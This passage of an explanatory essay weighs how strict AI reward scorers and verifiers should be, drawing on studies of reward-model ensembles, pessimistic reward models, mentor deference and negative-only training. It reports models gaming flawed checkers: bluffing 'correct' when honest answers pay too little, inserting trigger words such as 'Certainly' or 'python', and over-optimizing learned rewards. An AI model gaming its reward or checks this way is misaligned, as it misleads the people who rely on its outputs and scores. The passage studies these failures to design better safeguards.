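Now suppose the decision settles whether the arm uses the grip for its next thousand lifts. The loss from a false rejection is 100. The loss from a false acceptance is still about 1, because the arm breaks one object and then stops using the grip, so the threshold falls to 0.01. But if the arm's reward model scores broken objects as successes, the arm will keep breaking them. The loss from a false acceptance is then 1,000, and the threshold returns to 0.91.

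Training can also change what a score means. Egashira and colleagues tested a checker that accepted wrong answers if they were close enough to the right one. By about step 50, it accepted nearly every wrong answer the model gave, because the model had learned to give close ones. A threshold based on the checker's initial error rates would have been far too lenient by then.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) show in *Honesty Is a Race* how much a one-off comparison can miss. In one task, a model must say whether a program has a bug. The answer "correct" always earns b, because the reward doesn't test it. The answer "buggy" earns r if the model also supplies an input that makes the program fail, and nothing otherwise. When the program does have a bug, "buggy" is the honest answer and "correct" is a bluff, but the reward for "buggy" is too low whenever the model's input doesn't make the program fail.

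If the model's examples work with probability p, honesty earns a higher expected reward when pr > b. Bottman and Oblomkov relate this comparison to Chow's rule, a 1970 result about when to answer and when to abstain. They trained models on a logic task with the same structure, using two rewards that initially had the same average. One reward checked the model's evidence, and the other gave r at random with probability equal to the model's initial success rate.

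The comparison predicts that bluffing wins under both rewards when pr is 95% of b. All four lottery runs collapsed into bluffing. The four runs with the checker also moved towards bluffing at first, but recovered and gave the honest answer in 68% to 85% of the cases where bluffing was possible. The checker gave more reward as the model's evidence improved, so p rose before the honest answers had disappeared.

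This suggests starting with a generous payoff for honesty and lowering it later. On a harder version of the task, a model that first trained with a generous payoff stayed at least 67% honest after the payoff was cut to 92% of b. Models trained at 92% of b from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honest, and none was more than 47% honest after 160 steps. But the payoff can be too generous. When pr was three times b, two code models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct.

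### The case for pessimism

The best argument for a strict scorer is that a policy can exploit false acceptances until it has unlearned the task. Egashira and colleagues found that false rejections mostly caused delays, but they also tested arithmetic checkers that accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the models added it to their answers and mostly kept reasoning correctly, so accuracy rose but plateaued below its normal level. When the word was "python", they wrote lines of code followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

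The two checkers had the same kind of flaw, but the words they rewarded came with different behaviour. Egashira and colleagues measured whether answers containing a given phrase were better or worse than average before training. Rewarding a common phrase tended to cause collapse if it went with worse answers and a plateau if it went with better ones.

Egashira and colleagues warn against relying on initial error rates partly because of another test. They took the checker that accepted close answers and halved its margin, so that it accepted errors on only one side of the right answer. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training went worse.

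Using a perfect checker on one training step in ten repaired most of the damage in runs that would otherwise have levelled off. Runs that would have collapsed needed it on every second step. A designer who can't run trusted checks that often therefore has a good reason to prefer a scorer that rejects too much, provided it still accepts some good answers of every kind.

### Deferring to a mentor

Pessimism discourages an agent from trying new things, so a pessimistic agent needs some other source of new experience. In Cohen and Hutter (2020), *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, that source is a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent has many possible models of the world and believes each one to some degree. At every step it does the following:

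1. It keeps its most probable models until they cover a share s of its belief, such as 95%.
2. It finds the plan that does best in the worst of those models.
3. It draws a model of the world and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and works out how well the mentor would do.
4. It lets the mentor act if the mentor would do better by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

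Cohen and Hutter prove that such an agent probably never causes an unprecedented event by itself. For any event that has not happened yet, imagine a world like the real one except that all rewards stop once the event happens. Nothing in the agent's experience contradicts this world. If s is high enough, the agent keeps it among its models, so causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then either does something else or defers to the mentor.

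The designer doesn't have to list the events to avoid, though they must be simple enough for the agent's models to represent. The probability that the agent ever breaks a given precedent is at most

(1 − s)/(k·w),

where w is its initial belief in the true model and k is its belief in the imaginary world relative to that. If w is 0.1 and k is 0.01, keeping the risk below 1% takes an s of at least 0.99999.

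The proof applies to good events as well as bad ones. An agent this pessimistic assigns a worst-case value of zero to a better grip that nobody has tried, just as it does to a disaster. It can still improve on the mentor by choosing better among the mentor's own actions. In one example, the mentor flips a coin to choose between actions with rewards of 1 and 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

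Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. They give no bound on how long this takes, and the agent is practical to compute only for very simple sets of models. They also mention that in Gaskett's 2003 experiments, always assuming the worst case did more harm than good.

### Pessimistic reward models

Practical methods apply pessimism to the reward instead of to a whole model of the world. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and used the lowest of their scores. A much larger reward model stood in for the true reward. They also flipped a quarter of the training labels in some tests to imitate disagreement between human judges.

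When the best of up to 12,500 answers was chosen by the lowest score across several reward models, the true score never fell as the number of answers grew. It ended about 75% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were noisy, and about 30% higher when they were clean. In reinforcement learning, using the lowest score reduced exploitation but didn't stop it without a small penalty, of strength 0.01, for moving away from the original model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

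Taking the minimum score across several reward models prevents exploitation as long as at least one of them doesn't overestimate. But a single model that scores a good answer too low can make that answer lose. Suppose four models score a good answer at 0.9 and the fifth wrongly gives it 0.4. Its minimum is 0.4, so it loses to an answer that all five score at 0.5. Coste and colleagues also tested the average score minus a multiple of the variance. With their multiple of 0.5, the good answer gets 0.78 and beats the other answer, which stays at 0.5. This method worked about as well as the minimum in their tests, but the designer has to choose the multiple.

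Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the pessimism into one reward model. Their method, PET, starts from a model trained on human comparisons of summaries. A language model writes 64 summaries of a text, and PET picks the one that the reward model scores highest. It then adjusts the reward model to reduce

(score of the picked summary − score of an ordinary summary) + λ · (error on the human comparisons).

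The part in brackets lowers the scores of whatever the reward model currently scores highest. The error term stops this from going too far, because the reward model still has to predict which summaries people preferred. Xu, Kang and colleagues then trained policies on both reward models, with and without the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. The table shows how often another language model judged a policy's summaries better than those written by people.

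| Reward model | With the penalty | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic (PET) | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the penalty, PET helped a lot. But its best result was only 0.6 points above the ordinary model's best, so PET mostly served as a substitute for the penalty. Using both was worse than using either alone, much as a second layer of pessimism was unnecessary in the brain-stimulation simulation. These models had only a billion parameters, and the pessimism may need different tuning in larger ones.

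Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalise unusual answers instead. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. Its predictions are worse for answers unlike those it was trained on, so they subtract the prediction error from each answer's score. When they chose from 512 answers to each GSM8K problem, accuracy was 81.1% with the penalty and 71.5% without it.

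They also varied the weight of the penalty. Accuracy was 71.2% with no penalty, 76.0% at a weight of 0.4, 81.0% at 0.8 and 79.8% with the penalty alone. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning problems, the penalty alone gave 22.1%, the penalty and reward model together gave 11.0%, and the reward model alone gave 1.7%. Pessimism helped more when the reward model was worse, but it also lowers the scores of correct solutions that are original.

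### Whether more samples make up for false rejections

Advocates of strict scorers often argue that false rejections cost only time, because a system can generate more answers until one passes. The theorem from *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* supports this for best-of-N selection only if the scorer never accepts a bad answer. If p is now the share of answers that are good, and α and β are again the false acceptance and false rejection rates, the odds that an accepted answer is good are

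p/(1 − p) × (1 − β)/α.

Suppose 30% of answers are good and the scorer accepts 5% of bad ones. If it rejects 30% of good answers, 86% of the answers it accepts are good. That share falls to 77% if it rejects 60% of good answers. The next table shows the chance of getting a good answer, assuming that the answers are independent and that the system picks at random when several pass or none do.

| Number of answers | No false acceptances, 30% false rejection | No false acceptances, 60% false rejection | 5% false acceptance, 30% false rejection | 5% false acceptance, 60% false rejection |
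|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92% | 78% | 81% | 67% |
| 20 | 99% | 94% | 85% | 75% |
| 40 | Nearly 100% | 99.5% | 86% | 77% |

If there are no false acceptances, doubling the number of answers more than makes up for the stricter scorer's extra false rejections. But when false acceptances do occur, the stricter scorer does worse with 40 answers than the other does with 10, and no number of answers will make it do as well.

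Under the same formula, tightening a threshold raises the share of accepted answers that are good only if it cuts false acceptances by a larger factor than it cuts correct acceptances. In the example, correct acceptances fall from 70% to 40%, so false acceptances would have to fall from 5% to below 2.9%.

Real scorers can differ widely in how pessimistic they are. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* reports error rates for models that mark the individual steps of a solution. Qwen-PRM-7B accepts 95% of correct steps and 69% of wrong ones, while GenPRM-7B accepts 52% and 26%. Youden's J is 0.26 for both. If these error rates also held for whole answers, and 30% of the answers were good, the two models would do equally well at choosing between two answers. With many answers to choose from, however, GenPRM would pick a good one 46% of the time and Qwen-PRM 37%. The strict scorer is therefore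 better for a system that can generate many answers, although it rejects nearly half of the good ones.

### One setting that moves errors both ways

Xu and Denil tested how pessimistic to be when a reward model has only a limited set of scored examples. In their method, a second model sets the reward to zero wherever it predicts that the reward model is unreliable.

They trained the second model with the same positive-unlabeled method they used for their discriminator. The scored situations count as trustworthy, and the designer chooses what share of the agent's own experience to treat as trustworthy. This share, η, is the *class prior*.

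In the lifting task, the reward model gave rewards that were much too high when used without the second model. When the second model treated all of the agent's experience as untrustworthy, the rewards were much too low. Policies trained on these two sets of rewards performed about equally badly. The errors were smallest with η at 0.5, and the arm then did about as well as one trained on the true reward.

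In Xu and Denil's imitation experiments, a low η made the discriminator label everything as failure, including expert demonstrations it had not trained on. A high η made it label everything as success, including known failures. At 0.5 it classified both correctly. The best value depends on the task and the data, and Xu and Denil had to find it by trial and error. A designer could do the same with a small set of known successes and failures, lowering η if the discriminator labels failures as success and raising it if it labels successes as failure.

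Taking the minimum of several reward models did not solve the problem in these tests. On the simulated walker, it beat a single reward model at first, but the policy soon got worse because the agent had reached situations where none of the models was reliable and even the lowest score was too high. Coste and colleagues' models, by contrast, disagreed enough for the minimum to help, since an ensemble protects against errors that its members don't share.

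### Whether early caution can backfire

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that more conservative training led to more exploitation later. They trained Qwen3-14B on preferences from AI feedback, with three strengths of penalty for moving away from the original model. They then trained each version further using three small reward models, and treated its accuracy on GSM8K as the true reward. They measured damage by adding up the periods when the learned reward, relative to its starting value, exceeded the true one.

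| Strength of the penalty | Damage |
|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 |

The study compares only these three settings, in one family of models, and three unrelated numbers would come out in increasing order by chance one time in six. The penalty in the later stage also grew with the setting, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the damage came from caution in the earlier or later stage. The measure is also fragile because it ignores the periods when the true reward was ahead, which made up most of training.

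Sahoo and colleagues suggest that conservative training narrows the range of a model's answers, which makes the model easier to push into the reward models' blind spots. Their paper gives this little support, because the answers were almost equally random in all three versions, and the derivation in the appendix implies that a stronger penalty should make them more random.

A similar reversal is plausible, because policies trained with CQL also got worse when they moved from recorded data to practice, though for a different reason. Three data points don't justify choosing a weak penalty, and it makes sense to measure exploitation again whenever training moves to a new stage.

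### Training on rejections alone

A designer who distrusts a checker's acceptances could ignore them. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that many easily run checks can show that an answer is wrong but not that it is right. A failed test shows that a program has a bug, for example, but a program can pass a few public tests and still be wrong. On three sets of programming problems, 20% to 67% of the programs that passed the public tests were wrong.

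The NOPO method makes rejected answers less likely and never directly rewards accepted ones. The penalty on a rejected answer shrinks once the answer is less likely than it was under the original model. NOPO also multiplies the penalty by the share of accepted answers in the group, so a group with no accepted answers has no effect.

The next table shows how often Qwen3-4B solved a programming problem from CodeContests in at least one of several attempts.

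| Training | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

GRPO made the first attempt much better but reduced the variety of answers, so it fell behind the untrained model at 512 attempts. NOPO kept the variety but barely improved the first attempt, so it suits a system that can make many attempts and has a trusted way to pick the right one. GRPO would be the better choice for a user who wants a single answer, even with a flawed checker.

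NOPO depends on rejections being right, but they are often wrong. In the TinyV audit described earlier, 38.5% of the answers that a rule-based mathematics checker rejected were correct. If NOPO used that checker on similar answers, more than a third of the answers it pushed down would be correct. Xu, He and colleagues treat every program that fails its tests as wrong, which assumes that the tests contain no mistakes. They also tested NOPO on mathematics, with a language model checking its own answers for errors, and only 2.6% to 4.2% of those rejections were wrong.

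Those low figures come from a very lenient checker. The published rates for Qwen3-4B imply that the checker rejected about 6% of all answers. It accepted 87.5% of the wrong answers and rejected about 0.5% of the correct ones. About half of the model's answers were correct at that point. If the model improved to 90% and the checker's error rates stayed the same, about 28% of the answers it rejected would be correct.

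NOPO's weighting could make this worse. It pushes the model hardest away from a rejected answer when nearly every other answer to the question has passed. If the checker's error rates are the same for all questions, a rejection is also most likely to be a mistake on these easy questions. A designer using NOPO should recheck a sample of rejections during training, starting with the questions the model usually gets right.

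### Choices by situation

The right amount of pessimism depends first on whether the system can undo its mistakes and whether it can gather new data.

| | The agent can gather data | The data are fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **Mistakes are reversible** | Try uncertain options, and correct the estimates from what happens | Penalise options with little data, but only once |
| **Mistakes are irreversible** | Let a mentor or a safe trial supply the new experience | Use a strict threshold and send uncertain cases to a person |

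An agent that can safely try an option should often treat uncertainty as a reason to try it. Yu and colleagues adapted their penalty from an exploration method that gives a bonus for the error in predicting an unfamiliar situation. They turned the bonus into a penalty because their system only chooses among finished answers and gets no feedback on whether an unusual one was right.

With fixed data, the designer should check which safeguards are already in place before adding another. PET worked best without the usual penalty, and Coste and colleagues' method of taking the minimum needed only a weak one. If the agent will practise later, putting a floor under its estimates, as Cal-QL does, makes it less likely to unlearn good behaviour when practice starts.

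When mistakes are irreversible, designers have to explore in safer ways, such as the limited robot trials and the reviews of blocked requests described earlier. If no safe way to explore exists, the system will keep rejecting some good options, and designers have to accept that to keep it safe.

A trusted check changes the decision more than any adjustment to the scorer, because it adds a third choice. Suppose the check is always right and costs k. It is worth using whenever k is less than the expected cost of both accepting and rejecting, which gives two thresholds:

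reject if p < k/R, accept if p > 1 − k/C, and check everything in between.

If a false acceptance has a loss of 100, a false rejection 1 and a check 0.1, the system should reject answers with less than a 10% chance of being good, accept those with more than a 99.9% chance and check the rest. With the single threshold of 99%, it would reject an answer with a 95% chance of being good, for an expected loss of 0.95, while checking that answer would have a loss of 0.1. If the loss from a check were more than about 0.99, checking would never be worthwhile and the single threshold would apply again.
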